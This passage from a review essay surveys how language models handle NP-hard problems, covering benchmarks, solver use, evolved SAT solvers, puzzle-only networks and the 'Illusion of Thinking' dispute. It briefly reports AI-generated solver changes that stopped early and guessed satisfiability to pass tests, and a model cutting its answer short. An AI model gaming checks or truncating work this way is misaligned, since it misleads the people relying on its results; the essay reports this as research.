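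*The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) separates these kinds of failure most clearly, though only for five small or older models. It sorts responses into those that were correct, wrong, cut off or circular, and in an unreadable format. Llama3-70B was right on 52.6 per cent of satisfiable formulas but only 15.9 per cent of unsatisfiable ones. On the unsatisfiable formulas, 80 per cent of its completed responses falsely claimed that a solution existed, so a token limit did not cause most of these failures.

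In its written reasoning on those formulas, the model mostly proposed assignments and checked them instead of ruling out cases. Sourav and Balwani then told it to split the problem into cases, work out the forced values and look for contradictions. Accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas rose from 13.3 to 85 per cent. The study graded only the verdict on these formulas, not the proof, so some of the gain may have come from the new instructions making the model more likely to answer "unsatisfiable".

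## What changes when a model may write or call a solver?

A language model would need about 109 million tokens to write out the search for 11 pigeons and 10 holes. A short program that checked a million dead ends a second would finish all 3.6 million in under four seconds. The program has worst-case limits too, and would need about 15 days for 16 pigeons and 15 holes. But a program can easily solve many instances that are too large for a chain of thought.

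Tools also change what a test measures. Suppose an administrator asks a model to timetable a university's exams. The model must recognise the request as a search problem, ideally as map colouring, and formulate it by choosing the variables and turning each requirement into a constraint. It must then choose an existing method, such as a solver, or build one, such as a new backtracking program. A computer can then run the program to carry out the search. A model without tools must also do the search itself, and we can rarely tell from a wrong answer which of the four skills it lacked.

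### Writing programs for disguised problems

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* introduced P2NPCBench in October 2026 to test whether models can write programs that solve small instances exactly. Each of its 12 problem families pairs an NP-complete problem with a close relative in P. For example, colouring a network with three colours is NP-complete, but colouring it with two is easy because the colour of one point forces the colours of its neighbours. Another family is about building the cheapest road network. Connecting every town is in P, but connecting only certain towns, with the others available as junctions, is NP-complete.

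Twelve models each had one attempt at writing a Python program for each of 2,114 problem statements. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. These are some of the results, averaged over the families.

| Model | NP-complete problems | Problems in P |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.6% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21.2% | 75.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3% | 16.4% |
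| Average of all 12 | 35.4% | 63.8% |

Of the 144 combinations of a model and a family, 137 had lower accuracy on the NP-complete problem.

Raising the time limit from one second to ten lifted average accuracy on NP-complete problems only from 28.5 to 31.9 per cent. (These averages are below 35.4 per cent, perhaps because they weight the statements differently.) The small gain is weaker evidence than it seems against the obvious explanation, that the programs take too long. Ten times as much time lets an exhaustive search handle only about three more true/false variables, so correct but slow programs would also have gained little.

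The errors are more informative. Multiplying each failure rate by the share of failures of each type gives the frequency of that type across all test cases.

| Outcome | NP-complete problems | Problems in P |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 39% | 62% |
| Crashed | 27% | 9% |
| Wrong answer | 20% | 18% |
| Ran out of time | 14% | 11% |

Programs ran out of time almost as often on problems in P as on NP-complete ones, and crashes account for most of the gap between the two. Nearly half of the crashes came from malformed or cut-off code, and another 27 per cent from misreading the input format. Counting test cases probably exaggerates the role of crashes, since a program with a syntax error fails all its tests while a flawed algorithm may fail only a few. Still, failure to produce a valid Python file is weak evidence about a model's ability to solve NP-complete problems.

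These results don't test worst-case solving, because a reference program had already solved every test instance. A correct search program with sensible shortcuts would be enough. The gap shows that models are worse at writing such programs than at writing the more direct methods that work for problems in P. There are exceptions, because some methods for problems in P are intricate. For example, one problem is to colour the links of a network so that no two links at the same point share a colour. It is in P if the points form two groups and every link runs between the groups, but the models solved only 26.7 per cent of those statements.

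### How the benchmark chose its wording

Textbook wording might let a model recall a standard program without analysing the problem, so the benchmark's designers had one model rewrite each problem statement until other models failed to solve it.

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites the statement. It might move the task to a new setting, add true constraints that make no difference, or make a hard problem look as if it has an easy shortcut.
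2. Automatic checks test whether the rewrite still has the same answers and complexity class. For example, the reference program must reproduce every worked example, and a model from outside the panel must be able to solve the rewrite.
3. A panel of four models attempts it.
4. If any of them succeed, another model summarises the shortcut they used, and Gemini tries to block it in the next version. This continues for up to ten rounds.

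The accuracy of the 12 tested models on NP-complete problems fell from 61.4 per cent with the original wording to 41.9 per cent with the last rewrite. On problems in P it fell from 86.0 to 56.4 per cent, and on 2-SAT from 94.0 to about 45 per cent. A model that solves 2-SAT problems in their original wording presumably knows a suitable method, so much of this loss must come from failing to recognise the problem or misreading its details.

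Because the statements were chosen for being ones that a panel of four models got wrong, the scores do not estimate how often models would succeed on ordinary requests. They may be especially low for models closely related to those on the panel, which included a Qwen and a DeepSeek model. But the selection did not create the gap between problems in P and NP-complete problems. The gap was already 24.6 points on the original statements, and Kimi K3, which took no part in the rewriting, scored 87 per cent on problems in P and 37 per cent on NP-complete ones.

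The exact size of the gap is less certain. The overall NP-complete average of 35.4 per cent is lower than the averages on both the original statements and the last rewrites, which is odd, although longer chains of rewrites contribute more statements to it. Some rewrites are also faulty. Three students checked 480 of them and found that 20 changed the task or introduced an error. The benchmark leaves out those 20, but at the same rate about 70 of the unchecked ones would be faulty.

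### Translating a problem for an existing solver

A model can describe a problem to an existing solver instead of writing its own search program. *Translating finite-domain integer constraint models to CP/SMT/ILP/PB/SAT solvers with CPMpy* (2026) describes this division of labour as "model + solve", where "model" means a formal description of the problem. The user states the variables and constraints, and the solver searches for a solution.

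*Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) gives a small scheduling example. One batch of parts needs three units of time for welding and then two for grinding. Another needs four for grinding and then three for welding, and each machine handles one batch at a time. A language model writes the problem in a simple formal notation, and an ordinary program converts that into input for CP-SAT, a solver from Google. CP-SAT's schedule starts the first batch on the welder and the second on the grinder, swaps them at time 4, and finishes at time 7. No schedule can be shorter, because the second batch alone takes seven units.

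*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) tested how well language models formulate such problems. It took small instances of graph colouring, the knapsack problem and the travelling salesman problem and retold each as three everyday stories. In one colouring story, someone wants to hold as few birthday parties as possible without inviting former couples to the same one. In a knapsack story, a tourist with limited time in Paris chooses which attractions to visit. The dataset, EHOP, presents the same instance in each form, so any difference in accuracy comes from the presentation.

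The models either worked out an answer by reasoning or wrote Python code that passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial solver. The table shows how often two of the models found the best solution. The everyday figures are averages over the three stories.

| Problem and wording | GPT-4o, reasoning | GPT-4o, Gurobi | DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring, textbook | 60.0% | 56.0% | 100.0% | 91.3% |
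| Colouring, everyday | 55.3% | 12.2% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Knapsack, textbook | 50.0% | 89.3% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
| Knapsack, everyday | 47.8% | 81.8% | 62.4% | 99.3% |
| Salesman, textbook | 37.3% | 86.0% | 34.7% | 82.0% |
| Salesman, everyday | 28.2% | 48.9% | 22.7% | 76.4% |

The solver helped a great deal on the knapsack and travelling salesman problems but not on colouring, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 12.2 per cent on the everyday versions. The networks had at most nine points, which is trivial for Gurobi, so these failures must come from translating the problems for the solver.

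A second set of instances separates the difficulty of searching for an answer from that of translating the problem for the solver. Duchnowski and colleagues kept only instances on which a simple greedy method misses the best answer. On the textbook versions, GPT-4o's accuracy by reasoning fell to 25 per cent for colouring, 15 per cent for knapsacks and 21 per cent for the travelling salesman problem. With Gurobi doing the search, its accuracy on all three was slightly higher than on the first set.

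Failing to recognise the problem does not fully explain the effect of wording. R1's output named the underlying problem about 70 per cent of the time, and telling the other models which problem a story resembled usually did not remove the gap. Duchnowski and colleagues also reversed the rules. In one version of the colouring task, unconnected points must have different colours, and the networks are changed so that the original solution still works. R1's accuracy with Gurobi fell from 91.3 to 51.3 per cent, even though its output often included a remark that this was not the textbook problem.

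R1 failed for different reasons in the two conditions. Of 100 unsuccessful attempts by reasoning alone, 93 reached the token limit without a final answer. Of 100 unsuccessful attempts with the solver, 41 involved extra output after the answer, 32 Python errors, and 20 mistakes in copying the problem, such as leaving out a link in a network. Better software can prevent some of these errors. *Text2Model* (2026) translates problems into MiniZinc, a language that keeps the constraints in one file and the data in another. If a program supplies the data file, the language model does not have to copy the list of links.

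The models tested in EHOP are old by late-2026 standards. Newer models probably make fewer syntax errors, but P2NPCBench suggests that they are still sensitive to wording.

### Improving the solvers themselves

While the work on translation used a solver that people had already built, *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to build better ones. Its system, SATLUTION, started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, an annual contest in which solvers get up to 5,000 seconds per formula. One Claude model planned changes, another edited the code, and a cluster of 800 processor nodes tested each new version on the 400 formulas from the 2024 competition in about an hour. The system went through 70 cycles and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

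Yu and colleagues then ran the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition's formulas, which the system had not used.

| Solver | Formulas solved |
|---|---|
| Best three SATLUTION solvers | 347, 345 and 344 |
| 2025 winner (AE-Kissat-MAB) | 334 |
| 2025 runner-up (kissat-public) | 331 |

The figures in the table differ from the official results, in which the winner solved 327 formulas and the runner-up 321, because Yu and colleagues used their own, faster machines. They ran all the solvers on those machines, so the table's figures are comparable with one another.

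Yu and colleagues describe the competition winners as human-designed, but *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) reports that the developers of AE-Kissat-MAB had also used language models to optimise it. The result is therefore not a clean comparison between AI and people, though the evolved solvers also beat the runner-up.

People also wrote the testing software for SATLUTION and a set of rules containing basic knowledge of SAT solving. In a trial of 20 cycles without those rules, seven versions failed and eight were much slower. Some of the changes made the solver stop early and guess that a formula had a solution.

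Strict checking caught such changes. One program substituted each claimed solution into its formula, and another verified each proof that a formula had no solution. NP-complete problems suit this kind of automatic improvement because solutions are easy to check, whereas programs that interpret poems would have no such test.

SATLUTION extends the approach of AlphaEvolve, which Google announced earlier in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, has a language model change some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user usually provides. According to Yu and colleagues, AlphaEvolve works on a single file of up to hundreds of lines, while SATLUTION edits hundreds of files.

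*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google said in 2025 that AlphaEvolve's scheduling method recovers 0.7 per cent of its computing capacity on average, compared with the method it already used. This is good-enough solving, since nobody claimed that the schedules were the best possible. Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how closely polynomial-time algorithms can approximate the shortest tour. An open-source successor, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

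More recent systems have fewer fixed procedures. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested general coding agents, which decide for themselves which files to read, change and test. One was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra. The tasks included the travelling salesman problem, scheduling jobs through a row of machines, and three industrial problems from past competitions. The agents either improved an existing solver or started from scratch.

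The agents were good at improving existing solvers, and in several areas the gains carried over to new instances. When they wrote solvers from scratch, they outperformed the human-designed programs on the scheduling problem but remained far behind expert solvers on the travelling salesman problem and two of the industrial problems. Even their improvements to EAX, a strong program for finding short tours, were no larger than a simple change to one of its settings could achieve. Comparing against such a change is useful because an agent can add thousands of lines of code and still gain less than someone who knows which setting to change.

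With enough human guidance, an agent can build a competitive solver from scratch. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) describes one for formulas that combine logic with linear inequalities. The solver solved more formulas than OpenSMT, which had won the corresponding section of a 2026 competition. The work took about a month and 1,000 recorded changes, because the agent usually began with naive code and needed considerable supervision to make it efficient. Its training data may have included existing solvers, so it is hard to say how much of the method the agent came up with itself.

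### Inventing methods in programming contests

Programming contests test whether AI systems can devise methods for unfamiliar problems. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 optimisation tasks from contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. In one task, a program has two seconds to choose a set number of delivery orders from a list and plan a short route that makes each pickup before its delivery. Finding the best possible answer to such tasks is usually impractical, so the contests rank programs by how good their answers are.

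Imajuku and colleagues converted those ranks into a performance score, on which human contestants averaged 1,260. OpenAI's o3 scored 1,044, the highest among models that did not revise their programs to improve their scores. When four models had four hours to test and revise their programs, OpenAI's o4-mini reached 1,520, which would put it in the top 22 per cent of contestants. AtCoder's own rating system would put it in the top 12 per cent, but that system rewards occasional excellent results without penalising poor ones.

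The company Sakana AI also built a specialised system called ALE-Agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. On ten of the tasks, a basic version scored 1,167. Adding advice about standard techniques raised this to 1,264, and developing many programs in parallel raised it to 1,879. The full system tried about 1,000 programs per task, at a cost of about $100. It scored 2,285 on tasks from short contests but only 1,474 on tasks from contests lasting a week or more, which give people time to develop better ideas.

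ALE-Agent won a live four-hour contest against 804 people in December 2025. Sakana AI says this took 4,773 calls to language models and cost about $1,300. The task was to plan the purchase of machines that produce apples, machines that produce those machines, and so on. Hiroomi Nochide, who set the problem, had expected a greedy method followed by small improvements. ALE-Agent also rebuilt much of the plan at once, which helped it escape from mediocre solutions. Nochide was impressed but thought people were still better at the greedy part. Across all its contests, ALE-Agent ranked only about 66th among active contestants.

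OpenAI's systems improved quickly in AtCoder's annual finals. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions?* reports that the programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat one of them by about 9.5 per cent in a ten-hour contest in 2025. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organisers chose a problem designed to favour people for the next final, and OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score. In a separate contest requiring exact answers, OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a little extra software and no internet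 access.

Newer systems have also improved on the ALE-Bench results. *Organon* (2026) reports an average score 32 per cent above ALE-Agent's on the same ten tasks. An agent in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) wrote a program that outscored the winning human program on a task that involves drawing a polygon around some points and not others.

It is less clear how much the elaborate search procedures contribute. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simply sampling many programs from a model beat an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten tasks. A program may do well partly by luck on the public test cases used for that comparison, but the result fits the finding that ALE-Agent gained most from trying more programs.

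### Which skills do these studies test?

The table shows who or what provides each of the four skills. "Supplied" means that the researchers or users provide it.

| Study | Recognising the problem | Formulating it | Choosing or building a method | Carrying out the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of reasoning alone | Usually supplied | Usually supplied | Model | Model |
| P2NPCBench | Model | Model | Model | Model's program |
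| EHOP with Gurobi | Model | Model | Supplied | Gurobi |
| SATLUTION | Supplied | Supplied | Models, starting from five solvers | Evolved solver |
| AlphaEvolve | Supplied | Mostly supplied | Model, starting from a simple program | Evolved program |
| ALE-Bench | Model | Partly supplied | Model | Model's program |
| Lv and colleagues | Supplied | Partly supplied | Agent, sometimes starting from a solver | Agent's program |

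In ALE-Bench, for example, the contest supplies exact rules and a scoring program, but the AI system must decide how its program will represent a route or plan.

In every study that allows tools, a conventional program carries out the search. A high score is therefore no evidence that the language model could do the search in its own reasoning, whether or not tool use should count in a test of general AI. A low score does not necessarily mean that the search was too hard. In EHOP, GPT-4o did badly on colouring problems written as stories, even though it had a solver that could have coloured the networks almost instantly.

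None of these studies starts with the vague requests people make in ordinary life. The tourist in EHOP states exactly how much satisfaction each attraction in Paris will bring, and Duchnowski and colleagues acknowledge that real users often could not do this. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that even specialists spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and working out how to score the results. They often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing the system's output.

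## What does a puzzle score show about the breadth of a model's abilities?

A model that solves hard puzzles may be good at many other things, or only at those puzzles. Among general language models not trained for a particular puzzle test, puzzle scores seem to correlate with scores on other subjects. Training for the puzzles can remove this correlation, and some of the best puzzle solvers can do nothing else. The Sudoku results below concern limited exact solving and the optimisation results concern good-enough solving, so none of them concerns worst-case solving.

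### Networks that only solve puzzles

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a neural network with 27 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The language model DeepSeek-R1 has about 25,000 times as many. The smaller network has two parts, one that updates often and one that updates rarely, and it revises its answer repeatedly without writing out any reasoning. A few months later, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two parts with a single two-layer network called the Tiny Recursive Model.

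Given a Sudoku, the Tiny Recursive Model starts with a provisional answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. The network updates the notes six times and then the answer once. It runs this cycle three times per step for 16 steps, so each puzzle requires 336 passes through the same small network.

Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on 1,000 Sudokus with their solutions. Renaming the digits or reordering the bands of rows turns one valid Sudoku into another, so 1,000 shuffled versions of each puzzle gave about a million examples. Training took less than 36 hours on one graphics processor. The test used 423,000 other puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection so difficult that an efficient conventional solver backtracks an average of 22 times per puzzle.

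The table shows results for Sudoku, finding the shortest path through large mazes, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from two or three examples.

| System | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% |
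| Tiny Recursive Model, without attention | 5 million (Sudoku) or 19 million | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.8% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Not published | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.5% |

For the small systems, each percentage comes from a separate network trained on that kind of puzzle. A network trained on Sudoku takes in a grid and returns a grid, so it cannot translate a sentence. Even the design does not always work for other puzzles. The version that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes after training on mazes, although finding a shortest path is in P.

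Wang and colleagues' model scored 55 per cent on Sudoku after training on 1,000 examples, although they write that it reached near-perfect accuracy with that training set. The near-perfect results came from training on 3.8 million puzzles. The comparison with language models also favours the small networks, which were trained on the exact type of puzzle in the test. The language models date from early 2025, and newer ones are much better at logic puzzles.

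The ARC-AGI-1 scores are more surprising, because the test is meant to measure the ability to work out unfamiliar rules. A network with seven million parameters and no knowledge of language outscored DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not Grok 4, which scored 66.7 per cent. The small networks had trained on the worked examples from the test tasks, and they solved 1,000 altered versions of each task and gave the most common results as their final answers. A rank on this test is therefore weak evidence of breadth unless the same system has also taken other tests.

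Wang and colleagues describe their model as a step towards "general-purpose reasoning systems" and compare its two parts with regions of the brain. Later work suggests that the model's success depends more on repeatedly correcting a draft than on its two-part hierarchy. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) tested an ordinary recurrent network of the same size, without the hierarchy, and it solved up to 51.4 per cent of 500 new Sudokus. Repeated correction suits grids that have one right answer. Researchers have continued to develop the method, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists at least seven successors.

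There is less evidence of the opposite pattern, broad ability without puzzle skill. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, while GPT-5 and 11 other models had very limited success on 3-SAT formulas with more than 25 variables. But these were different models, and those that refuted the hypothesis may also be good at puzzles. The gap between broad ability and puzzle skill is smaller when models are allowed to write programs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 per cent of the NP-complete problems in P2NPCBench this way.

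### Does training on NP-hard problems help with other subjects?

If combinatorial puzzles exercised a general ability, practising them should improve a model's results elsewhere. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *NP-Engine*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small general language model. They trained it on ten NP-hard tasks:

- finding large cliques, finding large groups with no connections, and colouring networks
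- scheduling meetings
- dividing a network into two equal halves with few links between them
- subset sum, set cover and the knapsack problem
- the travelling salesman problem and finding a cycle that visits every point once.

The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. It moved from easy instances to harder ones and used about 5,000 examples.

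An answer in the right format earned 1 point, and one in the wrong format lost 1. An invalid solution lost another 1.5 points. A valid solution earned up to 1 point, depending on how it compared with the result of a conventional approximate method. For example, if that method found a 48-kilometre tour and the model found a 60-kilometre one, the model earned 48/60, or 0.8, plus 1 for the format.

On new instances of the ten tasks, the share of valid answers rose from 29.6 to 93.1 per cent, slightly above o3's 91.5 per cent. The average quality score, which counts invalid answers as zero, rose from 14.6 to 46.6 per cent of the conventional method's score, compared with 76.9 per cent for o3. Dividing the quality score by the share of valid answers gives the average quality of the valid answers.

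| Tasks | Valid before | Valid after | Quality of valid answers before | Quality of valid answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliques, unconnected groups, colouring | 11.0% | 89.7% | 28% | 31% |
| Meetings | 40.0% | 85.0% | 50% | 51% |
| Dividing networks | 67.0% | 99.0% | 51% | 54% |
| Subset sum, set cover, knapsack | 26.7% | 93.7% | 57% | 84% |
| Tours and cycles | 3.5% | 98.2% | 29% | 29% |

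Outside the fourth group, the model mostly learned to give valid answers rather than better ones. The scoring encouraged this, because replacing an invalid tour with one three times as long as the conventional method's gained 1.83 points, while shortening that tour to match the conventional method gained only 0.67 more. However, the valid answers before training may have come from easier instances, so the table could understate the improvement in quality.

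Scores on other subjects improved much less, with the average over five tests rising from 50.4 to 53.6. The logic score rose by 1.2 points, the two mathematics scores by 2.2 and 2.1, and the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, by 4.1. That 4.1-point gain is only eight more correct answers, which could easily be chance. The largest gain, 6.1 points, was in following instructions. Li and colleagues attribute it partly to their reward design, which is plausible because penalizing a model for the wrong format could also train it to follow instructions.

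Li and colleagues also report that training on more kinds of task improves the results on other subjects, but the trend is weak. The average reached as high as 52.9 after training on the travelling salesman problem alone, 53.0 after training on three tasks, and 53.6 after training on all ten. A model from the same family with twice as many parameters scored 59.8 without this training.

A small benefit from this training is plausible, but the experiment does not show that NP-hardness contributed to it. A useful control would give the same model as much practice on easy tasks that a program can check, such as sorting lists. A larger model might also learn better search methods from this training and use them more widely, but Li and colleagues trained only the seven-billion-parameter model.

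In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle, including satisfiability, graph colouring and Sudoku. They report that better performance on one kind did not carry over to others. Because they compared existing models instead of training one, this is only indirect evidence about whether practising one kind of puzzle would help a model with others.

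### Do puzzle scores rise with other scores?

Researchers can also compare many models on many tests and use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that would account for the correlations between scores. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on all the others, a single "general factor" accounts for most of the variation. A test's loading is its correlation with that factor.

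Studies of language models consistently find a strong general factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that this factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation across 12 tests, with an average loading of 0.81. Mathematics had the highest loading, at 0.96. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, with every loading above 0.76. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that the general factor accounted for almost 70 per cent, although two further factors were stronger than chance would produce.

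None of these figures is a loading for a combinatorial puzzle test. Li and colleagues gave seven untrained models both their NP-hard problems and the five tests of other subjects, so their results offer a rough substitute.

| Model | Valid answers to NP-hard problems | Average on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.1% | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.8% | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.6% | 50.4 |
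| InternLM3-8B | 35.7% | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.2% | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.2% | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43.4% | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on NP-hard problems | 93.1% | 53.6 |

Among the seven untrained models, the correlation between the two columns is 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Adding the trained model reduces it to 0.44. The trained model scores almost ten points lower than the 72-billion-parameter model on the other subjects, although someone who knew only its puzzle score of 93.1 per cent would expect it to do far better.

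Seven models are a small sample, and five of them belong to one family and differ mainly in size. A larger model usually does better on most tests, so two abilities can rise together without one depending on the other. Height and vocabulary, for example, rise together in children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. The larger studies have the same problem if they mix old and new models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also notes that the table of scores has large gaps, because researchers never ran the newer tests on early models and rarely run the old tests on new ones.

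A more informative analysis would separate what a puzzle test shares with other tests from what is specific to it. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a suitable method, the bifactor model, which treats a model's score on a test item as

score = a × g + b × s + error.

Here g is the model's general ability, s is its ability on that benchmark, and a and b are loadings. Training on NP-hard problems seems to have raised s a great deal and g only slightly. The method assumes that g and s are uncorrelated, which *AI Cartography* considers unlikely for real abilities. But without some way to separate the two, a high score could come from either.

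### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Low puzzle scores are also hard to interpret. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used four puzzles to argue that language models trained to reason at length still lack "generalizable reasoning".

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
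- In checker jumping, red and blue counters on a line must swap sides by sliding into the single empty space or jumping over a counter of the other colour.
- In river crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues tested several reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better at medium sizes, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight discs. The models failed at river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

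Two other results seemed to support the claim that reasoning had collapsed. The models wrote less reasoning near the point of failure, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping hardly helped.

#### Impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three. A model that recognised this would have scored zero on those puzzles.

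In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They argued that their conclusion still held because the models had already failed at three pairs.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble with puzzles that used a two-person boat, the size Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs, so not all reasoning models of the time shared the early failure. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest case was five pairs with a three-person boat.

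The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings but needs no search. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Nobody is separated from their agent. A boat for three cannot carry two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and plan who waits where. At most five pairs can cross this way, and for five, few plans work. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this to the critical region in random 3-SAT, where the hardest instances also lie between easier ones and impossible ones.

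#### Long answers

Lawsen also objected that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models to write out. With n discs, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move takes about ten tokens. Twelve discs therefore take about 41,000 tokens, and 13 take about 82,000, more than the models' limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the instances with more than 12 discs.

The token limit does not explain the failures at eight discs, since 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggested that models sometimes cut their answers short, and quoted one output that said "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, which stopping early does not explain. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed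 at around eight discs.

Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always succeeded. The trial was small, as Lawsen acknowledges, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it. At most, the result shows that they could write a method, which is a different skill from carrying it out for thousands of steps.

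A model that knows the method can still fail suddenly as the puzzle grows, because one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong and every extra disc doubles the number of moves. If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will solve 77 per cent of puzzles with eight discs, 36 per cent with ten and under two per cent with 12. Utsho and colleagues treat an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching and expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually. This example undermines that test, because the model's score collapses even though it follows the right rule equally reliably at every size.

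Real errors are not independent, however. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied long repetitive tasks, a class that includes arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi. They propose that small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism build up over the length of the task until the model produces a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, r for the noise and q for the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it becomes

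accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. Accuracy stays near 100 per cent for short tasks and then drops quickly. From a length at which it is 99 per cent, for instance, doubling the length three times gives 68, 25 and 7 per cent.

The formula fitted most of their results, which came from giving about 200,000 prompts to three models, but it failed completely in one case. It would also explain why Shojaee and colleagues still saw a collapse after removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, because inaccurate attention does not depend on that randomness.

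Engineers can reduce such errors without making the underlying model better at search. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of many language-model calls that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

#### Length, search and complexity class

A simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, although the puzzle needs so many moves that it looks like a hard search problem. On odd-numbered moves, the solver moves the smallest disc to the next peg, cycling through the three pegs in a fixed order that depends on the number of discs. On even-numbered moves, the solver makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disc. With three discs this takes seven moves, and the solver never has to compare alternatives or backtrack.

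The other puzzles combine length and difficulty differently.

| Puzzle | Length of solution | Difficulty of choosing moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n discs | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | A fixed rule gives each move |
| Checker jumping, n of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | At most two legal moves at a time, but some lead to dead ends |
| River crossing, boat for four | Roughly two crossings per pair | A fixed rule gives each crossing |
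| River crossing, boat for three | Short, since at most five pairs can cross | Needs some search |
| Blocks World, n blocks | Roughly proportional to n | Easy for a valid plan, NP-hard for the shortest |

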